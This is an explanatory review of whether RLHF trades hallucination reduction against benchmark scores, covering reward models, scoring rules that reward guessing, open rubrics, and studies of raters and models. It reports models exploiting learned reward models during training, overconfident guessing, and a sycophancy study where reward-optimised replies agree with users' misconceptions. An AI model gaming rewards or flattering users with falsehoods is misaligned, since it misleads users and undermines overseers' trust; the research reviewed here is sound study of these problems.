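# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback trade off hallucination reduction against other benchmark scores?

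## The training method, the scores and the question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model to give answers that people like. Developers apply it after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of text. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model predicts people will prefer. OpenAI used RLHF to make ChatGPT, and the developers of most leading chatbots have used it since.

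A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Chatbots still produce them, and one obvious remedy is to have the model say "I don't know", or say how sure it is, when it is likely to be wrong. But this may lower the model's ranking. Developers rank models by public votes and by benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with a scoring rule. If models that express uncertainty rank lower, developers have a reason to release models that guess. RLHF may also teach models to guess if the people whose judgments it uses prefer confident answers.

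### From human comparisons to a tuned model

Pretraining alone produces a model that continues text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Meta's large model Llama 3.1 405B before tuning. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model adds George W. Bush and then continues with text about internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

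The standard method for turning such a model into an assistant comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) made InstructGPT from GPT-3 in three steps.

First, a team of about 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The training set had about 13,000 prompts.

Next came the reward model, which gives any answer a number standing for how much people would like it. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and for each pair the reward model trains to minimise

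$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the answer that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other answer, and $r$ the reward model's number. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, so the result works as a probability that a person picks $y_w$. Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. (This is the Bradley-Terry model, which also turns votes into ratings on public leaderboards.) No term in the formula refers to truth. A false answer earns a high reward whenever people tend to prefer answers like it.

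The final step is the reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for this. The quantity to maximise, averaged over prompts and answers, is

$$r(x,y)-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability for the model produced by the first step. The subtracted term is a penalty that grows as the model gives more probability to answers the starting model would rarely have given. It is needed because the reward model only approximates human preferences, and a language model trained hard enough against it will produce answers that score well but that people would not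 like. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the starting model.

Human feedback is also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that reward models predicted the choices of contractors whose data they hadn't been trained on 69.6% of the time.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a popular variant, DPO, which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs with a simple loss, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Many experiments use DPO because it is easier to run. People's biases in comparing answers can enter through DPO just as they can through a reward model, so DPO experiments are also relevant to the question about human feedback if humans supplied the preferences.

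### Rewards for correct answers

Since late 2024, another kind of reinforcement learning has developed alongside RLHF. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of open models, named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR; "correctness-based RL" is a plainer name. It keeps RLHF's objective but replaces the reward model with a checking function, which gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and nothing otherwise. The checker may be a rule that compares final results in mathematics or a set of tests for a computer program, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that it can also be a model that judges whether two expressions are equivalent. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the approach famous, rewarded correct answers and correct formatting. It avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because the models being trained had exploited them in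 large training runs.

The difference between the two methods matters a lot for hallucination. A checker of this kind gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Under RLHF, the reward for "I don't know" depends on what the reward model learned from human comparisons. It could be higher or lower than the reward for a confident error, and we can't tell which without measuring it.

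Much of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns correctness-based RL. These experiments help show how training on a scoring rule affects a model, but they are weak evidence about the effect of human raters because they don't include any. *KARL* (2026) reports that researchers turned to automatic checks because teaching abstention through preferences takes large amounts of carefully prepared data, and that these checks, in their standard form, tend to raise a model's confidence and make it abstain less. *TIAR* (2026) likewise holds that right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also uses correctness-based RL, but changes the reward so that "I don't know" earns some credit.

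Finished models don't show which method causes a side effect either, because most were trained with both human feedback and checkable rewards. Lambert describes Tülu 3's training as roughly a million example answers, then a million preference pairs, then 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training mixed checkable rewards with preference-based reward models. If such a model hallucinates a lot, human feedback may or may not be the cause. Lambert also notes that many developers of reasoning models drop the penalty for drift, since their training runs are longer and their rewards harder to game. A side effect that appears under one method may therefore be weaker or stronger under the other.

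### Four scores and one worked example

An abstention is a refusal to answer because of uncertainty. Take a test on which every question has a single right answer, and let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $w$ the number of wrong ones and $a$ the number of abstentions. Then:

- Accuracy = $c/(c+w+a)$
- Error rate = $w/(c+w+a)$
- Hallucination rate = $w/(w+a)$
- Net score = $100\times(c-w)/(c+w+a)$

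*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this hallucination rate and this net score for a 6,000-question test from the firm Artificial Analysis. It also allows for partly correct answers, which count in the denominators but neither add to nor subtract from the net score. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "hallucination rate" for what the list above calls the error rate, and the two rates can differ greatly for the same model.

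Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of being right on each of the other 40. If it guesses on all 40, it will get 10 right and 30 wrong on average. It could instead abstain on all 40. If its developers have made it too cautious, it might also abstain on 10 of the questions it knows the answers to, which is over-abstention.

| | Always guesses | Abstains when unsure | Over-abstains |
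|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Abstained | 0 | 40 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Error rate | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Hallucination rate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Net score | 40 | 60 | 50 |

The guesser scores ten points higher on accuracy but twenty points lower on net score, because each guess has a 25% chance of gaining a point and a 75% chance of losing one. This ranking depends on the size of the penalty. If a wrong answer lost only a third of a point, guessing and abstaining would tie at 60.

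Three quarters of the model's guesses are wrong, but its hallucination rate is 100%, because the rate covers only the questions that a model did not get right, and a model that never abstains answers all of those wrongly. A model with 99 correct answers and one error would also have a hallucination rate of 100%. The rate therefore reflects how readily a model guesses instead of abstaining, and it is a poor guide to how many falsehoods a user will meet. It also fails to separate sensible caution from excessive caution, as the two right-hand columns show. Net score does separate them, but it is also flawed, because a model that abstains on everything scores zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that zero would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of the 36 came close to abstaining on everything, and the most cautious attempted 42% of the questions.

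Real models can score much like the invented ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but by the formulas above its hallucination rate is about 99%, compared with 33% for the newer model, and its net score is −51, compared with −4.

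Calibration is a separate property that measures how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Good calibration helps users who see the model's confidence and take it into account, but it does not by itself prevent false answers. If the guessing model in the table attached "25% sure" to its 40 guesses and "100% sure" to the rest, it would be perfectly calibrated and still give 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence, which has no calibration error.

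### Three things a model can lose

A model trained to hallucinate less can lose points because of how a benchmark is scored, lose abilities during training, or lose approval from human judges. Some of these trade-offs may occur without the others.

The table isolates the accuracy lost to the scoring rule. Both models have the same knowledge, but the one that abstains when unsure scores ten points lower because accuracy gives no credit for "I don't know". The other model gained those ten points through lucky guesses, which are useful to a person who wants a best guess and can check it, but less useful to a person who will act on the answer without checking it. The loss is reversible, so telling the model to guess and seeing whether its accuracy recovers is a way to detect it. Kalai and colleagues did this on SimpleQA with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini's accuracy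 was 16.0% and o4-mini's was 20.6%. When they told the models that only correct answers earned credit and to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini rose to 21.8% and o4-mini scored 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy had come from abstaining, and so had its lower error rate, which rose from 20.8% to 76.7% with the same instruction.

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the loss of an ability that changing the prompt does not restore. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension, common-sense sentence completion and translation from French. They reduced these losses by mixing some pretraining into the reinforcement learning. The resulting model beat GPT-3 on the common-sense test but still trailed it on translation and reading comprehension. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well, because it lowered the reward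 and never fully restored reading comprehension. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) treats the tax as a form of forgetting. In its experiments, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse as the reward rose, and the methods that reduced the forgetting also lowered the reward somewhat.

*Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the tax persists in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. After tuning on the full helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, the model's alignment score rose from 61.64 to 65.40, and its average on five general benchmarks fell from 76.86 to 71.51. The largest drops were in following exact instructions (80.55 to 70.68) and in school mathematics (84.91 to 76.27). "I don't know" is seldom a sensible reply to these tasks, so lost skill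 is a more likely explanation than more frequent refusals to answer. Tuning on a random selection of the data kept most of the alignment gain, with a score of 64.80, and lowered the general average less, to 74.77. But this tuning was for helpfulness, and an alignment tax from RLHF as a whole does not show that the part of training that reduces hallucination causes it.

Approval is the hardest of the three to predict from first principles. Someone who hears "I don't know" in response to 40 of 100 questions may well prefer a chatbot that always answers, especially when the answers are hard to check. But raters can also favour caution. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to reward humility about what a model can know, and they suspect that this taught the reward model to favour hedging. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that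 there was no way to predict it accurately. RLHF also trains directly on approval, unlike benchmark scores. If raters do favour confident answers, they will give a cautious model lower marks, and training on their comparisons will make a model less cautious.

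## Why accuracy scoring favours guessing, in theory and in a test on four models

Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech argue that hallucination persists because models can gain points by guessing when a test scores only accuracy. They claim that developers use accuracy to choose between models, so the models that reach the public guess too. They released the paper as a preprint through OpenAI in September 2025, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 with an experiment on four leading models. Kalai and colleagues prove that accuracy scoring favours guessing, but their claim about developers is a conjecture with much thinner evidence.

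### Why abstaining is never the best move

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". A question has $N$ plausible answers, and as far as the model can tell, answer $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$. At least one of the answers is correct, so the probabilities add up to at least 1, and the likeliest answer must have a probability of at least $1/N$:

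$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_N\ \ge\ 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \max_i\, p_i\ \ge\ \frac{1}{N}\ >\ 0$$

The model's most likely answer therefore has an expected score above 0. Abstaining scores 0, so it is never optimal, however unsure the model is.

The gain from guessing can be tiny. OpenAI gives the example of guessing an unknown birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. A model that guessed the birthdays of 365 strangers would on average get one right and 364 wrong, and it would still score higher on accuracy than a model that answered "I don't know" every time.

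The proof still holds when a model has web search, because a search can find nothing and a wrong guess still loses no points. The proof assumes that some answer other than "I don't know" is correct, which isn't true in a few tests. For example, one question in BBQ, a test for social bias, is which of two people probably planted a bomb. The text gives no evidence against either, so "I don't know" is the right answer. The proof also shows only which strategy earns the most points, so experiments are needed to find out whether any real model has learned it.

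The way answers are scored matters because pretraining always leaves models unsure of some facts. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has never read. Alan Turing found that the share of items in a sample that occur exactly once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. Kalai and colleagues use this estimate to prove that a pretrained model's error rate on patternless facts is at least roughly the share of them that occur once in its training data, even if the data contain no errors. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Country capitals occur many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The bound applies to models that are calibrated in a weak sense, as pretraining tends to make them. A model can escape it by abstaining, so later training could in principle remove these errors.

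### The penalty that makes abstaining worthwhile

Exam boards have long had a remedy, which is to subtract points for wrong answers. India's engineering entrance exam does this, and the American SAT used to. Let a correct answer earn 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer $-L$. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer when its expected score is above zero:

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-L)\ >\ 0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\ >\ \frac{L}{1+L}=t$$

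The number $t$ is the correctness threshold. With no penalty it is 0, so every guess is worth making. A penalty of 1 puts it at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75% and a penalty of 9 at 90%. (The preprint pairs 75% with a penalty of 2, which is a slip.)

The model in the earlier example knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it always guesses, it gets 70 right and 30 wrong, for a score of $70-30L$. The two versions that abstain make no errors, so the penalty doesn't affect their scores.

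| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Always guesses | Abstains when unsure | Over-abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| 1 | 50% | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| 3 | 75% | −20 | 60 | 50 |

At a penalty of 3 points, the guesser scores lower than a model that refuses every question, which would score 0. Even the over-cautious model beats the guesser once the penalty is more than two thirds of a point.

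A grader can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving $t$ points for an abstention and 0 for an error. With $t=0.75$, the guesser still gets 70, the model that abstains when unsure gets $60+40\times0.75=90$, and a model that refuses everything gets 75. The order is the same as before, and only the scale has changed. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment because they think it is easier to follow. If abstaining earns 75% credit, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

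The right amount of caution depends on the penalty for wrong answers, which is a problem when nobody states the penalty. If the model in the example instead had a 60% chance of being right on each of the 40 doubtful questions, guessing would give 84 right answers and 16 wrong ones. At a penalty of 1 it should guess, because it would score 68 points, against 60 for abstaining. At a penalty of 3 it should abstain, because guessing would score only 36. A developer who doesn't know the penalty can't build a model that does best under both. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose the open rubric, a test question that states its own scoring rule, so that one model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high.

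All this assumes that the model has a usable estimate of $p$. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule, in which a correct answer earns $1-t$ and an error loses $t$, and cautions that such a rule provides an incentive but doesn't ensure that a model's estimate of its chance of success is accurate. A badly overconfident model will still answer too often, even if it follows the rule perfectly.

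### Ten benchmarks and their scoring rules

Kalai and colleagues examined four prominent leaderboards in June 2025, and the ten benchmarks on them, to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. Two of the leaderboards, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine several existing benchmarks. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, are benchmarks with their own rankings.

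Nine of the ten benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MuSR are multiple-choice or exact-match tests. Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH compare a final result with the reference answer. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also reports a calibration error, but its main score is accuracy. IFEval checks whether a text follows instructions such as a ban on commas, and SWE-bench runs unit tests on repairs to real software.

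The exception is WildBench, in which a language model scores replies to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions reserve 3 and 4 for replies that don't help the user in a meaningful way, and give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues infer that "I don't know" might get a 3 or a 4, less than a fair answer containing a hallucination. The inference is plausible, but it is based on the instructions rather than on measured scores.

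The count is accurate but overstates the problem a little. IFEval's rule hardly penalises a cautious model, because "I don't know" isn't a sensible response to a request for a 300-word summary without commas. The criticism applies better to SWE-bench, where a programmer may well prefer an honest "I couldn't fix this" to a broken repair, but both get the same score. The sample is also small and a bit dated. The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, and HELM contains hundreds of other tests, some of which do accept "I don't know". Scores that penalise errors have since appeared, including AA-Omniscience's net score.

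The proof doesn't apply to Chatbot Arena, the best-known public ranking by votes, which was not one of the four leaderboards. Voters there compare two anonymous replies and can prefer "I don't know" to a false answer, so an abstention doesn't automatically score zero.

### Four models that abstain when their answers disagree

In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tested whether the usual scoring would favour or penalise a real method for reducing hallucination. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy was not intended to be SimpleQA's headline number, but developers often report it that way.

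In this method, the model answers the question twice, independently, then sees both answers and judges whether they are consistent. If they are, the first answer stands. Otherwise, the model abstains. The idea is that a model tends to repeat what it knows, whereas its guesses vary between attempts. Kalai and colleagues compared this with the average score of the same two answers without the check. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, did the grading.

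The table gives the results under the ordinary prompt, which doesn't mention scoring. Error rates are accuracy minus net score, calculated from rounded figures, so they may be off by a point.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with the method | Error rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 43 → 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 5 → 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 2 → 21 |
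| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 7 → 14 |

Accuracy fell and net score rose for all four models, so whether a developer adopted the method would depend on which of the two measures they used.

The method removed fewer right answers than wrong ones on all four models. For GPT-5, it removed about 37 answers per 100 questions, of which roughly 7 were right and 30 wrong. By the threshold rule, this improves the score whenever the penalty for an error is more than about a quarter of a point. The corresponding figure is about 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.4 for Grok 4 and just over 0.5 for Gemini 3 Pro, whose discarded answers were right about a third of the time. So even a modest penalty, slightly above half a point per error, would justify using the method with all four models on these questions.

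A smaller test showed a similar crossover. *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that lets a reasoning model abstain and scores it under several penalties for errors. With a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the method scored slightly below the baseline when errors carried no penalty (13.98 against 14.31) and when the penalty was a quarter of a point (10.28 against 10.39). It scored slightly above the baseline at half a point (6.59 against 6.47) and led by more at a full point, although both scores were negative there.

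The agreement check needs three calls to the model instead of one. Neither accuracy nor net score reflects this, and Kalai and colleagues did not adjust for the expense. The check also can't catch an error that the model makes consistently, which is probably why between 9% and 20% of replies were still wrong. SimpleQA asks for single facts, but in a biography with thirty claims, two drafts will nearly always disagree somewhere, and abstaining from the whole biography would be a poor response.

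### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues then repeated the test with open rubrics. They ended each question with a sentence stating the credit for abstaining, using thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

| Model | No penalty: accuracy, without → with the method | Penalty of 1: net score, without → with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 73% | 46 → 55 |
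| GPT-5 | 50% → 51% | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 51% | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46% → 47% | 14 → 17 |

The method now helped every model at every penalty, including zero. With no penalty for errors, the instruction is never to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of checking whether they agreed. The resulting gain of one or two points comes from having a second attempt. It doesn't show that abstaining is harmless to accuracy, which the proof above rules out. The open rubric lets the system switch abstention off when it isn't wanted. A developer can therefore install a cautious method without losing points on accuracy tests, provided the test instructions state that errors carry no penalty.

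Without the method, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37% under the ordinary prompt and 46% when told to guess, so caution explained much of its apparent weakness. Its gap to GPT-5 shrank from 12 points to 4. Stating a penalty of 1, also without the method, raised net scores from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4, with smaller gains for the other two models.

Telling the models to guess also let OpenAI's GPT-5-mini overtake the older o4-mini on accuracy. Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-5-mini had declined 63.2% of the questions and o4-mini only 2.6%, and GPT-5-mini already had a much higher net score (−5 against −56). The reversal on accuracy is statistically solid, but the final gap is only 1.6 points. The test set-up can change accuracy by more than that. OpenAI's September 2025 post reported GPT-5-mini's accuracy under the ordinary prompt as about six points higher than the *Nature* version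 did.

GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Without the instruction to guess, about 43% of its answers were right. When told to guess, it answered roughly 62 more questions per 100, but only about 6 of those extra answers, or 9%, were right. A reader who wants reliable facts therefore loses very little when this model abstains.

### Do models follow a stated penalty?

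Open rubrics work as intended only if models adjust to the threshold stated in the question. The four models Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the agreement check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found even less adjustment in *Honesty over Accuracy*. They told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions came from school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time while getting more than 10% of answers wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its answer is more than 99% likely to be right, so almost every model would have scored higher by abstaining far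 more often.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 and asked models how confident they were. The models' stated confidence and rate of abstention changed little. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. When the researchers themselves discarded each answer whose stated confidence was too low for the penalty, all ten models scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 and above. For example, GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09.

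Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. Their figures support this only in part. All ten models still scored below zero on the exam after the correction, so they would have done better by answering nothing. The models' expected calibration errors were also very large, from 0.47 to 0.85. On questions this hard, the models were poor at estimating their chances of being right, as well as at acting on those estimates.

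It is unclear why Kalai and colleagues saw models adjust when these two groups saw almost no adjustment. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most SimpleQA questions without being prompted to, but did badly on Humanity's Last Exam when wrong answers were penalised, so the kind of question may matter as much as the model. A model may detect an unfamiliar name more easily than an error in a long calculation. The wording of the prompts also differed, with one group offering credit for abstaining and the others threatening a penalty.

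*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tests the effect of wording most carefully. Moon gave Kalai and colleagues' instruction to 12 small open models, drawn from four families at three training stages each, and asked them short factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should increase abstention, but it lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 without it. Describing the rule as a loss of points, instead of as credit for abstaining as in the original, gave 24% abstention at the 75% threshold, so that difference in wording explains little, at least for small models.

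Besides misjudging their own knowledge, the models barely responded to the threshold even when they were told how likely an answer was to be correct. In another test, Moon showed each model an answer it had given earlier, along with the probability that it was correct and the threshold, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means the threshold has no effect, the average was 0.04, though some models may also have used their own estimate of whether the answer was correct. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored much higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to answer questions themselves, with the line offering "I abstain" in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

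These models have 3 to 32 billion parameters, and frontier models may behave differently. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, Moon's small models did not abstain detectably more at 90% than at 75%, whereas Kalai and colleagues' frontier models did. Still, the jump from 20% to 91% is a reason to interpret such tests cautiously, because a model that abstains more after reading a scoring rule may be responding to the mention of abstention rather than to the size of the penalty. Only a comparison across several penalties can distinguish these explanations.

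Software outside the model can apply the threshold instead, but it still needs an accurate estimate of each answer's chance of being right. Moon based this estimate on the model's own assessment, corrected against questions with known answers, and let an answer through only if the estimate passed the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell, as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 4% at 90%. The method clearly beat the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold. But when Moon fitted the correction on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a set about more obscure subjects, the method did worse than the line at the 75% threshold.

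Kalai and colleagues concede a more practical objection to open rubrics, which is that people who use chatbots seldom state a penalty. Someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that errors lose nine points. A model that obeyed every stated threshold would still need a default for ordinary conversation, which open rubrics don't provide. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but that ranking fits any threshold between 0 and 100%.

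### From an incentive to a cause

The experiment on four models shows that accuracy scoring rewards guessing, but not that this incentive made any model hallucinate. OpenAI's post also says that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues applied their method to finished models without training them, so the fall in accuracy reflects the scoring rule rather than a change in what the models knew. The experiment therefore can't show whether RLHF made these models more or less willing to guess, or whether training them to abstain would damage other abilities. The *Nature* version lists RLHF among the methods that have reduced hallucination.

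The argument also depends on what developers do with the scores. Kalai and colleagues point out that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the ten benchmarks, and argue that developers in effect optimise these scores when they choose data and algorithms. But publishing scores is weak evidence of how a company picks its models. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scored below the older o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy. One release doesn't refute the claim that developers generally optimise these scores, but it shows that a lower accuracy score on one benchmark need not stop a release.

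Accuracy scoring favours guessing more directly in correctness-based RL, where the benchmark's scoring rule is also the training reward. The proof then applies to the training itself, and no developer has to prefer the model that guesses. Mohamadi and colleagues blame such training for the near-absence of abstention in their tests. Testing finished models can't establish that cause, and they went on to train models with penalties.

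Lack of knowledge is the other obvious cause of hallucination, and it is hard to separate from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) observes that Kalai and colleagues name both causes but don't separate them empirically. It compares requests for real but obscure sources with requests that have no true answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve a source in both cases, but the honest reply differs. The SimpleQA experiment has no such comparison, since every SimpleQA question has an answer.

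*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation altogether. It argues that a language model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer but only computes the next token, so rewards can change the style of what it generates but not the need to generate something. Models do only compute the next token, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and rewards can raise or lower its probability like that of any other string. A single added instruction cut GPT-5-mini's non-answers from 63.2% to 1.5%, and the questions it had been declining were mostly ones it would have got wrong. Its abstentions therefore depended on both the instructions and whether it was likely to answer correctly.

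For RLHF the arithmetic is different, because the reward model can give an abstention any value at all. Let $r_c$ be the average reward for a correct answer, $r_w$ for a confident wrong one and $r_a$ for "I don't know". If correct answers earn more than wrong ones, and if we ignore the penalty for drifting from the starting model, answering brings more reward than abstaining when

$$p\ >\ \frac{r_a-r_w}{r_c-r_w}$$

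With rewards of 1, $-L$ and 0, this is the earlier threshold. But suppose raters rarely notice errors, so that a correct answer earns 2, a confident error 1.5 and "I don't know" only 1. The right-hand side is then −1, so the model should always guess. If raters instead check facts, so that an error earns −1 and the other rewards stay the same, the model should abstain whenever it is less than 67% sure.

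## Do raters and reward models prefer confident answers?

Whether RLHF encourages guessing depends first on the people who judge the answers, often crowdworkers with only a few minutes for each. The claim that raters prefer confident answers comes largely from three studies from 2023 and early 2024. In one, raters overlooked errors in assertive text. In another, they sometimes preferred a persuasive falsehood, and in the third, they slightly disliked hedges such as "I'm not sure, but". Later studies measured reward models and found a much stronger preference for confidence.

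### What raters overlook and what they mark down

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how well a single overall score reflects the errors in a text. The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most written by four language models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, including false claims and refusals of reasonable requests. A separate group rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. A regression estimated that refusals lowered the rating most and that factual errors lowered it much less.

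If raters treated "I don't know" like these refusals, they would score it below a confident error. But the refusals were replies such as "I'm sorry, I can't help you with that" to requests for a summary or a product description. The prompt usually contained what the model needed, so raters had good reason to mark a refusal down. They might be more lenient with a model that admits it doesn't know a stranger's birthday. The crowdworkers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals (0.64 against 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement), and noisy labels make a regression underestimate how much errors lower ratings.

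A second experiment varied the tone by giving five models hidden instructions. One instruction asked for a "cautious, defensive and uncertain" style and another for an authoritative and persuasive one. Crowdworkers marked the errors in 1,500 responses, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. The table shows the share of responses with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
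|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers found the fewest errors in assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per style, so their error rates are rough, but the gap for assertive responses is too wide for the small sample to explain. A lack of sources doesn't explain it either, because the researchers told crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. Crowdworkers earned 60 pence per pair of responses and a median of over £13 an hour, so the median crowdworker spent less than three minutes reading two responses and checking both for seven kinds of error.

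Ratings of quality also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that good answers may sound more assertive. The cautious responses got the lowest ratings, but the hidden instruction that produced them also told the model to act as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, which changes the content as well as the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin instead. Refusals also rose from 3.5% to 24%. A rater who wanted the recipe would mark such replies down whatever they thought of hedging.

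Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters can prefer a well-written falsehood to a correction. For each of 266 misconceptions, they prepared two replies to a user who believed it. The first corrected the user and explained why. The second agreed with the user and was the one a reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise as false.

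The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions themselves, so the result reflects persuasion rather than flattery. The test is severe because few ordinary hallucinations are the best of 4,096 attempts. But RLHF also trains a model to produce whatever scores highest, and a long training run may lead it to similarly convincing falsehoods.

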